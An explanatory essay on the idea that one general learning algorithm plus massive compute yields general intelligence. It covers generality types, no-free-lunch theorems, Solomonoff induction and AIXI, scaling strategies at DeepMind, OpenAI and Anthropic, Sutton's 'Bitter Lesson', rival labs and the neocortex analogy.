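# One general algorithm and massive compute: the "solve intelligence" strategy, the evidence that it generalises, and takeoff speed

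## What "one general algorithm" means

Several leading AI laboratories hold that one fairly simple learning procedure, given enough data and computing power, will produce general intelligence, the ability to learn and carry out a wide range of tasks as people do. Many who hold this view therefore want to build the general system first, then use it to work on disease, energy, mathematics and other problems. The view also bears on *takeoff speed*, which is how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If one procedure underlies every skill, improving it might improve all of them at once.

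Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, summarised the idea in December 2025 during a public argument with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta. LeCun held that human intelligence only looks general to humans. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes Hassabis's reply that, in theory, a system with a general architecture could learn "anything computable given enough time and memory" and data. *Computable* here means that some computer program could produce the right output. Hassabis counts both the human brain and today's large AI models as approximate examples of such systems. His statement covers what a system could eventually learn, but not how much time, memory and data it would need or whether one trained system would have all the skills at once.

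### Three kinds of generality

A *learning algorithm* is the procedure that turns data or experience into a trained system, called a *model*. People who call AI "general" may be describing the algorithm or the model, and they may mean any of three things by the word.

*Method generality* means that the same learning algorithm succeeds in many domains when trained from scratch in each. A music teacher can use the same routine (play it slowly, fix the mistake, play it again) to train a good violinist and a good flautist, though neither pupil can play the other's instrument. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a machine example in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book on AI risk. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could not even play checkers, while a variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, also broke records in chess.

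*Model generality* means that one trained model performs well in many domains, all of which its training covered. Similarly, family doctors can treat rashes, sprains and ear infections because they have studied each one.

*Transfer* means that training in one domain improves performance in another that wasn't part of the training. For example, someone who has learned Spanish can read much of a Portuguese newspaper without having studied Portuguese.

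In experiments, some of the three can hold without the others. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on 165 gigabytes of raw text, image or audio data, alone and in combination, and measured how well each network could compress files. The same method worked for all three kinds of data, and a single small network could compress several kinds well if it had trained on them. But transfer to kinds of data absent from training was generally weak, unlike in much larger models.

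The difference matters for the plan of building intelligence first. A laboratory with method generality alone would still need data and a new round of training for every problem. Unsolved problems have no worked answers to train on, so solving them requires either transfer or a system that can learn the new domain by itself.

People also confuse what a system can do with what it can learn. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) sorts definitions of artificial general intelligence by whether the system must already be able to do tasks or must be able to learn them. A model can fail an unfamiliar task today even if its learning algorithm would let it master the task with a week of practice.

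### How a neural network learns

The learning algorithm is, for now, a way of training *neural networks*. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes standing for words. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the output to the next layer. The last layer's output represents an answer. Large models have billions of weights or more. Before training, the weights are random, so the answers are worthless.

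Training needs a score for how wrong the network's answers are, called the *loss*. Suppose a network has one weight, $w$, and multiplies its input by $w$. The input is 3, the right answer is 12, and $w$ starts at 2, so the network outputs 6 and the squared error is 36. A slightly larger $w$ would make the error smaller, so the algorithm raises $w$ a little. Repeating this step moves $w$ gradually towards 4, and the procedure is called *gradient descent*. It works the same way with billions of weights. The algorithm calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves them all a small step, and repeats with the next batch of data.

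*Pretraining* is the first stage in making a language model. The network processes an enormous amount of text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Measured in bits, the loss is 1 if that probability was one half, 3 if it was one eighth, and 0 if it was one. Grammar and geography both help to predict text, so gradient descent tends to build something of both into the weights, even though nobody teaches them explicitly.

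*Reinforcement learning* works by trial and error. The learner, called an agent, takes actions in an environment, which returns observations and a number called the reward. Training makes the rewarded actions more likely. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter illustrate the setup with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess 1. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps track of results will find out and change its guess without being told the right answer.

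*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. A bigger network needs more compute for every step, and more data means more steps.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved what are now called the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which seem to rule out a good general learner.

Three kinds of mushroom, A, B and C, are each either safe or unsafe to eat, so there are eight possible ways to label them. A forager learns the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. One rule is to guess that C has the same label as A, and another, perverse rule is to guess the opposite.

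| Labels seen for A and B | Labels still possible for C | Guess by "same as A" | Guess by "opposite of A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | yes or no | yes | no |
| yes, no | yes or no | yes | no |
| no, yes | yes or no | no | yes |
| no, no | yes or no | no | yes |

Each row covers two of the eight labellings, one with C safe and one with C unsafe. Any guess in that row is right for one and wrong for the other, so each rule is right in four cases out of eight. A more complex rule can't do better, because it can use only the labels of A and B, and every combination of those is compatible with either label for C. If all eight labellings are equally likely, every learner is right exactly half the time.

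Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through similar cases with bowls of oatmeal and object to the assumption that all labellings are equally likely. This amounts to assuming that A and B carry no information about C, and so that learning is impossible. It is therefore unsurprising that all learners tie. They argue that Wolpert needs to justify the assumption and never does.

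Any rule that draws conclusions from data alone will do badly in some situation where another rule does well. So every such rule must have an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some explanations of the data over others. Whether a general algorithm is possible then depends on whether one bias suits most of the problems that people actually face.

### Preferring simple explanations

The usual candidate is simplicity. Suppose that uniform labellings are more common than mixed ones: all-yes and all-no have probability 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each. After the forager sees that A and B are safe, only all-yes (1/4) and yes-yes-no (1/12) remain, so the odds are three to one that C is safe too. Over all eight labellings, "same as A" is now right two thirds of the time and "opposite of A" one third. But this gain comes entirely from the assumption about which labellings are common.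 If mixed labellings were the more common ones, the same rule would be wrong more often than right.

People make this sort of assumption constantly. Legg and Hutter give the example of the intelligence-test sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone continues with 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58 next.

To turn "simple" into mathematics, theorists use *Kolmogorov complexity*, written $K(x)$: the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs $x$. A trillion zeros have low complexity, since a short loop prints them. A long random string has no program much shorter than itself. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff built a theory of prediction on program length. The *Solomonoff prior* gives a string $x$ the weight

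$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is a universal computer, one that can run any program, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $x*$ means any output that begins with $x$. The formula adds up the weights of all programs whose output starts with the data seen so far, and a program's weight halves with every extra bit of length. To predict the next symbol, we compare the total weights of the programs that continue the data in each possible way.

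Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) state in *Learning Universal Predictors* that if the shortest program behind a stream of data is $N$ bits long, this predictor makes fewer than $N$ errors and after that none. Each error removes at least half of the remaining weight, because the programs that predicted the wrong symbol held at least that much and are all eliminated. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below $2^{-N}$, because the true program is never eliminated. The weight can therefore halve only about $N$ times, which limits the number of errors.

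No machine can run the method, because there are infinitely many programs and no general procedure can tell which ones run forever without printing anything. The result also depends somewhat on the choice of $U$, since a programming language with a built-in chess command makes chess look simple. This has a limited effect on prediction, because a fixed-length translator turns programs for one universal computer into programs for another, so the bound on errors changes only by a constant.

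*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that learning theory can justify a preference for simplicity only relative to a model the user has already chosen. That seems right, and it makes whether the world favours short programs an empirical question.

### The Legg–Hutter measure and AIXI

Prediction is only half of what an intelligent system does; it also has to act. Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, and Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is

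$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ again favours simplicity, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20. Deep Blue scores very low because it earns almost no reward outside chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that records which actions have earned reward after each observation scores higher.

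AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, has the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. After each observation, it reweights the hypotheses by how well they predicted it. It then takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward across all of them, and repeats the process. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because actions that reveal something useful already have a high expected reward.

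*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, explains that AIXI is optimal only in an average sense. No agent earns more reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight, but other agents can do better in a particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car, which nobody would want AIXI to drive because it starts out knowing nothing about roads. A system built for driving would do better than AIXI at that task, but worse in almost all other environments.

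AIXI is uncomputable, like Solomonoff induction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also showed that an unlucky choice of universal computer can make AIXI behave drastically badly, with no constant to limit the damage. A predictor avoids this problem because it sees the data whatever it guesses, whereas an agent's actions affect what it sees. If the agent's starting weights strongly favour environments where any departure from routine brings disaster, it may never depart from routine and so never find out that it was wrong. For this reason, Leike and Hutter call the Legg–Hutter score "entirely subjective", which is a serious criticism of a measure Hutter himself helped propose.

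This theory applies primarily to method generality. AIXI is a learning algorithm, as Genewein and colleagues point out, so the fair comparison is with a network design plus its training procedure, not with a finished language model.

### Pretraining as approximate universal prediction

*From AGI to ASI* nevertheless uses the pretraining loss to connect AIXI to the way laboratories build language models. Suppose half the sequences in the training data come from a trick coin that always lands heads and half from a fair coin, and a network has just read two heads. The trick coin produces two heads every time and the fair coin a quarter of the time, so the odds are four to one for the trick coin, and the prediction with the lowest average loss is a 90 per cent chance of heads. If a tail then turns up, the coin must be fair, and the best prediction immediately drops to 50 per cent. A network trained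 long enough to minimise loss on such data will behave this way with its weights fixed, because it has learned to infer from each sequence which coin produced it.

If we replace the two coins with all computable sources, weighted by simplicity, perfectly minimising the same objective yields Solomonoff's predictor. Grau-Moya and colleagues tried a small version of this by training networks on the output of random programs run on a universal computer. Larger networks predicted better, and large ones transferred some of what they had learned to other kinds of sequence. The largest networks matched the best possible predictor on one family of sources for which that predictor is known. The proof behind the experiment assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent the answer, and training that can find it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the last two assumptions unrealistic.

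Internet text covers a very wide range of sources and tasks, although it is not the output of random programs. Genewein and colleagues therefore suggest viewing pretraining as a resource-limited approximation to universal prediction that improves with scale. Other theoretical work indicates that the predictor can provide most of what AIXI needs, apart from planning. Laboratories now supply planning through reinforcement learning and through search while the model runs. On this reading, they might be able to take the current approach a long way without meeting a fundamental obstacle.

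The same report attaches serious caveats to its arguments, which it describes as "neither complete nor conclusive". They depend on sufficiently expressive networks and sufficiently powerful training. Today's models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning. Known brute-force approximations to AIXI need rapidly growing compute for each equal step in intelligence. Average performance over all computable worlds may also be the wrong target for systems meant to be useful in this one. Engineers also developed modern AI mostly without the theory.

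### What real networks do

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested whether actual networks share the preference for simplicity. They generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from $(2+i)\times i$, and measured the probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, assigned to each. The probability fell exponentially as the formula grew longer, much as in Solomonoff's prior, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly. Training on human text might explain this, so they also tested its predecessor, GPT-2, with random weights, before any training. It still produced simple sequences far more often than would be expected by chance.

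In their oddest experiment, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, turned each column into a pixel, and trained small image-recognition networks on the meaningless pictures. The networks learned the tables well. The researchers also showed that the labels in real datasets compress far better than random labels could, so the no-free-lunch theorem's equal-likelihood assumption is false for real data. This is good evidence for method generality, but the researchers trained a new network for each table, so the results have no direct bearing on transfer.

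A language model is not a Solomonoff predictor just because both favour simplicity, although *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that it comes close to one. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) tested the idea directly in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They gave 26 language models streams of digits from a known class of small programs and compared them with a simple predictor that only counts how often each symbol has appeared. A mixture that gives such a counter a tenth of its weight can never fall more than $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits behind it. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. The models were fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters, and streams of digits are very different from their training data. The result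 is strong evidence that language models do not literally perform universal induction, but much weaker evidence about how useful an imperfect approximation can be.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) considers a trained predictor whose total loss exceeds the ideal by a small amount $\eta$. Its extra prediction error is also of order $\eta$ when averaged over environments, weighted by their share of the training data. But in a single environment with share $w$, the extra error can reach the order of $\eta / w$. If $\eta = 0.01$ and the environment makes up one millionth of the data, $\eta / w$ is 10,000. A model can therefore do well on average and still fail badly in a rare environment, because its errors can be concentrated after an opening that almost never occurs in training. Those errors add very little to the total loss, but an environment that always starts with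 that opening triggers all of them. The paper also shows that the extra error shrinks when the training data gives more weight to the tasks that matter, so how general a model is depends on the choice of data as well as on the algorithm.

### Whether an affordable algorithm is general enough

Hassabis's side of the dispute with LeCun depends mostly on his phrase "given enough time and memory". Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real learners have finite energy. As a learner divides that energy among more tasks, the share for each approaches zero, so a specialist should beat a generalist at the specialist's own task. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, but Goldblum and colleagues have the stronger argument there, since real problems share structure that the theorem assumes away. The energy argument doesn't depend on the theorem, and Hassabis concedes that any practical system has to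 specialise to some degree. Goldblum and colleagues add a limit specific to *transformers*, the network design behind today's language models. A transformer does a bounded amount of calculation on each input, so it cannot carry out some quite simple algorithms.

The budget argument assumes that tasks compete. If learning to program also makes a model better at planning an experiment, a general system learns once what two specialists would each have to learn, so it uses less of the budget. How often that happens, and at what scale, depends on the tasks and the particular networks. No theorem here gives the amount of compute at which one learning algorithm becomes good enough at medicine, mathematics or housework, or shows that a laboratory could afford it.

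## The "solve intelligence" strategy at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Theory can't say whether an affordable learning algorithm would be general enough, so DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to find out by building one. All three plan to create general intelligence first and apply it to other problems afterwards. The plan has four premises:

- Intelligence is one problem. Proving a theorem, designing a drug and running a company have so much in common that progress on the common part helps with all of them.
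- The problem has a compact solution, meaning a short learning algorithm and not thousands of separate tricks.
- Compute is the main thing missing. Researchers already have the algorithm, or something close to it.
- The solution pays for the other problems. Working on intelligence first will cure a disease sooner than working on the disease.

Any of these could be false even if the others are true. For example, intelligence could be one problem with a messy solution. Or a general system could arrive so late, and cost so much, that specialised tools have already done most of the useful work.

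### DeepMind's two steps

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Its mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to make the world a better place or, as Hassabis liked to put it, to solve everything else. Hassabis gave more than thirty hours of interviews for *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a history of the company. The book describes his ultimate goal as solving the mysteries of biology and theoretical physics and bringing about great material abundance.

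To measure progress, the founders drew on Legg's work with Hutter, which defined intelligence as success across a wide range of environments. DeepMind would build many environments, make them steadily harder, and see how much reward a single agent could collect across them. Games were the obvious place to start because a computer can play them far faster than people can, the score serves as the reward, and good human players provide a standard of comparison. DeepMind's researchers also thought that an agent should learn from its own stream of observations and actions, which a video game easily supplies, rather than from symbols that a programmer had already interpreted.

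For years DeepMind's results fell short of Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which scores one agent across all environments. DeepMind's method was general in that one algorithm could reach superhuman level at various board games and Atari games, but DeepMind had to retrain it for each game, as Kahn explained in *Did DeepMind just make a big step toward more human-like A.I.?* (2021).

The work also needed more money than the founders could easily raise. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history, the investor Peter Thiel backed DeepMind in 2010 but by late 2012 had declined to invest more, partly because of the cost. Facebook, Google and Elon Musk all tried to buy the company. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis thought Mark Zuckerberg couldn't see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google in 2014 mainly because it could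 credibly promise enough compute. Hassabis also hoped to gather the best researchers into a single team, like the Manhattan Project, an approach that makes sense if intelligence is one problem with one solution. Musk and others ended that hope when they founded OpenAI in 2015.

DeepMind came late to language models. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, but OpenAI worked out how to scale it up and sell it. The *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". The reviewer adds that DeepMind fell behind because it underestimated *scaling laws* around 2019. These are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data or compute, so a laboratory can use them to estimate how good a bigger model will be before paying for it. DeepMind's ideas about learning probably contributed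 too, since a network that predicts other people's text never acts or sees the consequences of acting.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and about five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes Google's AI groups scrambling to catch up. DeepMind had believed in general methods and large amounts of compute from the start, but spent years on a different method from the one that took the lead. Even if a compact solution exists, a laboratory that believes in one may not recognise it.

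### OpenAI and scaling

OpenAI was more willing to trust existing techniques. Hao (2020) reported in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, a profile for MIT Technology Review, that half the laboratory's staff bet on human-like AI arriving within 15 years. The profile describes two theories of how to get there. In the first, all the necessary techniques already exist, and researchers only have to work out how to scale and assemble them. In the second, *deep learning*, the training of many-layered neural networks, won't be enough, and the field needs an entirely new approach. Most researchers held views between these two, but OpenAI sided almost entirely with the first. Most of its breakthroughs had come from applying far more compute to ideas from other laboratories.

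In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company decided around 2017 to seek much more compute than it had planned to use. Several projects had kept improving as they got more compute, including agents that learned by playing against themselves, robotics, and an early language model. OpenAI then concentrated on a few kinds of research that could make use of the extra compute. In mid-2023, a project called RLSlow gave its researchers confidence that they could also scale up the training of *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

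Such different projects all improved with more compute, which is good evidence that the method is general, although Pachocki naturally names the ones that scaled well. He also credits researchers with new algorithms, but regards these largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling", because progress on algorithms tends to go with access to compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* finds the same association, noting that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. But it attributes much of this to hiring, because the laboratories with the most compute can also pay the most and often poach researchers from the others. The association therefore can't separate the contribution of compute from that of the researchers.

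OpenAI's leaders are more confident that the solution is compact. In his 2024 blog post *The Intelligence Age*, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that humanity had discovered an algorithm that could learn "any distribution of data", or really the rules underlying the data. This is close to Hassabis's claim about learning anything computable, and it leaves open the same question of how much data and compute the algorithm needs. According to Pachocki, AI comes mostly from repeating "a straightforward optimization step" many times on an enormous amount of compute. Only the learning algorithm is compact, and Pachocki says the resulting model is too complex for its overall workings to be described in a way that people can fully understand.

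### Amodei's seven ingredients

Anthropic's version of the strategy predates the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" when he was at OpenAI. He dates it to 2017, but he also remembers that GPT-1 had just come out, and OpenAI released that model in 2018. He described the document to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Its thesis was that clever new techniques don't matter very much and only a few things do, of which he thinks he listed seven.

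| Ingredient | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Raw compute | More calculation for training |
| Quantity of data | More examples to learn from |
| Quality and breadth of data | A wide enough range of examples for the model to generalise |
| Length of training | More steps of improvement |
| An objective that can scale very far | A score that keeps rewarding improvement, such as the pretraining loss or the reward for reaching a goal |
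| Normalisation and conditioning (two ingredients) | Numerical stability, so that a very large training run doesn't break down |

Large networks can't train without the item in the last row. If each of 100 layers makes the numbers passing through it 10 per cent bigger, they come out nearly 14,000 times too big, and if each makes them 10 per cent smaller, they shrink by a factor of more than 37,000. In either case, gradient descent can barely improve the network.

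Amodei attributes much of the models' generality to the breadth of their training data, not just to compute. He recalls that GPT-1 trained on a fairly small collection of fiction, and that getting better at that fiction did not help much with other kinds of text. OpenAI trained its successor, GPT-2, on a broad collection of web pages, and it began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression on numbers it had never seen. GPT-2 was also a much bigger model, so this comparison can't separate the effects of data breadth and model size.

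Amodei says that reinforcement learning now scales as pretraining does: scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise *log-linearly* with the amount of training. Each tenfold increase in training raises the score by about the same amount. If the first tenfold increase raises a score from 40 to 50, reaching 60 takes a hundred times the original amount of training. Steady progress therefore requires exponentially growing compute, which helps to explain why the laboratories keep buying so much of it.

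Patel objected that companies now build many practice tasks to teach models to use particular programs, such as Slack, and that a person with a good general ability to learn wouldn't need them. Amodei replied that Anthropic builds such tasks for variety, so that the model will generalise beyond them, just as nobody tries to cover every possible sentence in pretraining. He conceded a "genuine puzzle" about *sample efficiency*, which is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Models train on trillions of tokens, while no person encounters trillions of words. Amodei suggests that pretraining partly plays the role that evolution played for people, and that a trained model can then learn quickly from the material it is given. He guesses that the puzzle won't matter in the end, but it could matter a good deal for the plan of solving everything else, because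 many unsolved scientific problems come with very little data.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

Amodei says that his hypothesis is basically the same as the one in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a famous essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who later won the Turing Award. Drawing on seventy years of AI research, Sutton argues that researchers often try to build knowledge into their programs, which always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher. In the long run, however, he argues that the gains level off and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses growing amounts of computation for learning and for *search*, which means trying out many possibilities.

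Sutton supports this with four histories:

- In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.
- Go followed the same course twenty years later, with the addition of learning through self-play.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s. Deep learning has since gone further in the same direction.
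- In computer vision, deep networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by hand.

Sutton's underlying explanation is that compute keeps getting cheaper, while most researchers work as if the amount they have were fixed. Suppose expert knowledge makes a program as good as a plain one with ten times the compute. If the price of compute halves every two years, a plain program will reach that level on the original budget in just under seven years, which is longer than most research projects last. But the expert program can use the cheaper compute too, and it will still be ahead if its built-in knowledge still multiplies the value of compute by ten. The argument therefore depends on built-in knowledge no longer helping as compute grows. That was true of hand-written chess rules but need not be true of every kind of human design.

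The obvious objection to Sutton's essay is that successful systems still contain a lot of human design, including the vision systems it describes. Sutton says that modern networks use only "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". In a *convolution*, the network applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. A detector covering three pixels by three needs nine weights, however large the image is. Connecting every pixel of a 100-by-100 image to every unit in a layer of the same size would take 100 million. The convolution needs fewer weights because its designers knew that a cat in the left corner looks like a cat in the right corner. This is a symmetry, and Sutton's essay lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in.

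A narrower version of the lesson still holds. Designers should build in broad assumptions that make learning more efficient at every scale, but not detailed content that the system could learn for itself. In 2025 Sutton himself called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and added that it might not hold for the next seventy years.

### Sutton's objection to language models

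Many people cite Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" as a reason to scale up language models, but Sutton doesn't. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that these models lack the core of learning. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal because the prediction changes nothing in the world. He argues that without a goal no answer is better than any other, so the model has nothing to check its knowledge against. In his view, a language model therefore learns what a person would say in a situation, but not what would happen if it acted. It also doesn't learn from events after training, so a user's unexpected response leaves its weights unchanged.

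Sutton accepts that language models use massive computation, as his essay "The Bitter Lesson" recommends. But they also absorb a great deal of human knowledge, and the supply of human text is limited. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models eventually. If that happens, language models would be another example of the mistake his essay describes.

Patel asked why a lab couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience, given that models trained in roughly this way had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can calculate the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world by observing them. He added that researchers could always have begun with human knowledge and moved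 to scalable methods later, but that in practice this had always turned out badly, perhaps because people become attached to the approach they know.

The complaint about goals is weaker than it once was. Laboratories now train language models with *verifiable rewards*, which are given when an automatic check finds that the model's final answer is correct or its code passes a test. This gives the model a goal and a standard of correctness. Transformer credits such training with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, although most of what the models know still comes from pretraining. Sutton's complaint about learning after training is harder to answer. Amodei points out that models adapt well to their *context*, the text they are working from, but this doesn't change their weights.

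Sutton also doubts that current methods produce transfer. He argues that gradient descent finds some solution to the problems in the training data, but that nothing in it favours solutions that also work elsewhere. When networks do generalise well, he thinks it is because researchers kept adjusting them until they did. This is a stronger form of the human-design objection to his own essay. He is probably wrong that nothing favours good solutions, since Goldblum and colleagues found a bias towards simple sequences even in an untrained network. But researchers chose that network's design, so the finding doesn't rule out his explanation.

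### The rival laboratories

In 2025 and 2026, investors put billions of dollars into companies whose founders think the large laboratories are scaling the wrong thing, at least in part. Most of these founders accept that intelligence is one problem with a fairly general solution, but they disagree about what that solution is.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, left to start the company Safe Superintelligence. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that the company had raised $3 billion and that the public knew little else about it. Sutskever thinks an age of scaling ran from about 2020 to 2025 and an age of research has followed. He doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform AI, mainly because today's models generalise much worse than people do.

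LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build *world models*, systems that learn to predict what will happen next, including the effects of actions. According to Transformer, his design compresses what it observes into a more abstract description, without the unimportant detail, and makes predictions about that description rather than about every pixel or word. LeCun's case rests largely on how badly language models handle the physical world.

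David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research from 2013 to 2026, stays closest to DeepMind's original plan. In April 2026 he raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which he wants to be "a place where the full ambition of the reinforcement learning paradigm can flourish". Its systems are meant to learn entirely from experience, without imitating human data. By September investors valued the company at $5 billion (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Silver is betting on a general learning method. As Transformer notes, the same way of learning might work for both chess and protein folding, even though what a system learned about chess wouldn't automatically help it fold a protein.

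Sutton has started a company too, called Oak Lab. Constantin reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) that Sutton left Keen, the AI company of the games programmer John Carmack, to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. A human brain uses about the same power. Oak Lab starts from what Sutton calls the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. No amount of training in advance can cover it, so an agent has to keep learning. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode with Oak Lab's founders, Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

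Unreasonable Labs goes against "The Bitter Lesson" more directly by combining language models with the explicit symbolic reasoning that deep learning displaced. It raised $13.5 million in March 2026, a small fraction of what the others have raised.

### What spending and products bear out

Spending is clearest on compute. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that even Silver's company, which rejects language models, made a deal with Google Cloud to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips within months of raising its first billion dollars. Spending only shows what people believe. Stronger evidence is that the products have kept improving as the laboratories scaled them, and according to Transformer there is little hard evidence that this will stop soon.

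That makes compute necessary, but not necessarily the main thing missing. Start-ups that build world models also pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads, because nobody can download enough of that kind of data. The field may also need new ideas. Hassabis puts the chance that it still needs one or two big ones at about 50 per cent, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new network designs.

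The premise that intelligence is one problem gets mixed support. OpenAI and Anthropic sell single models that write code, answer medical questions and operate computers. But Pachocki says that current algorithms generally improve easy-to-measure skills faster than hard-to-measure ones. He also believes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research "with additional focus". If only progress on a common core mattered, extra work on one subject would add little.

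Mike Brock's more basic objection, in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), is that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. Legg and Hutter collected some 70 definitions of intelligence, and no two quite agreed. Brock's objection is a problem for claims that one system is twice as intelligent as another, but less of a problem for the strategy, which only needs the same training to improve many useful abilities at once.

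Partly general AI systems already bring in a lot of revenue. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 or 10 billion in 2025. In 2021, when such sales were still small, Kahn described general intelligence as a moonshot in which reaching the goal was somewhat beside the point, because the attempt attracted talented people and produced useful narrow tools. Anthropic's revenue doesn't show that building general intelligence first is the quickest way to solve a particular scientific problem. DeepMind's best-known scientific success, AlphaFold, was built specifically to predict protein structures.

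The first of OpenAI's three stated priorities is an automated AI researcher, which would contribute to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves the research or software that produces the next AI. The second is scientific progress and economic growth, and the third is a personal general AI for everyone. Pachocki says OpenAI doesn't prioritise mathematics because it considers two things more urgent: self-improvement and automated research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do the right thing by human standards. He strongly expects that the current speed of progress could continue into self-improvement. He also thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until laboratories share safety standards.

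## The brain as a precedent

Biology gives some support to the premise that intelligence has a compact solution. People learn chess, surgery and computer programming with an organ that evolved long before any of them existed, so evolution can't have supplied a special mechanism for each. If the brain does this with one learning algorithm, the laboratories are looking for something that already exists in nature.

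The argument is mainly about the *neocortex*, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which handles sight, hearing, touch, language and much of reasoning. Its layered structure is broadly similar throughout. In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that it repeats one basic circuit, a narrow column of cells running through the layers. On this view, the visual cortex processes sight because the nerves from the eyes lead to it, and it would have processed sound if it had been connected to the ears.

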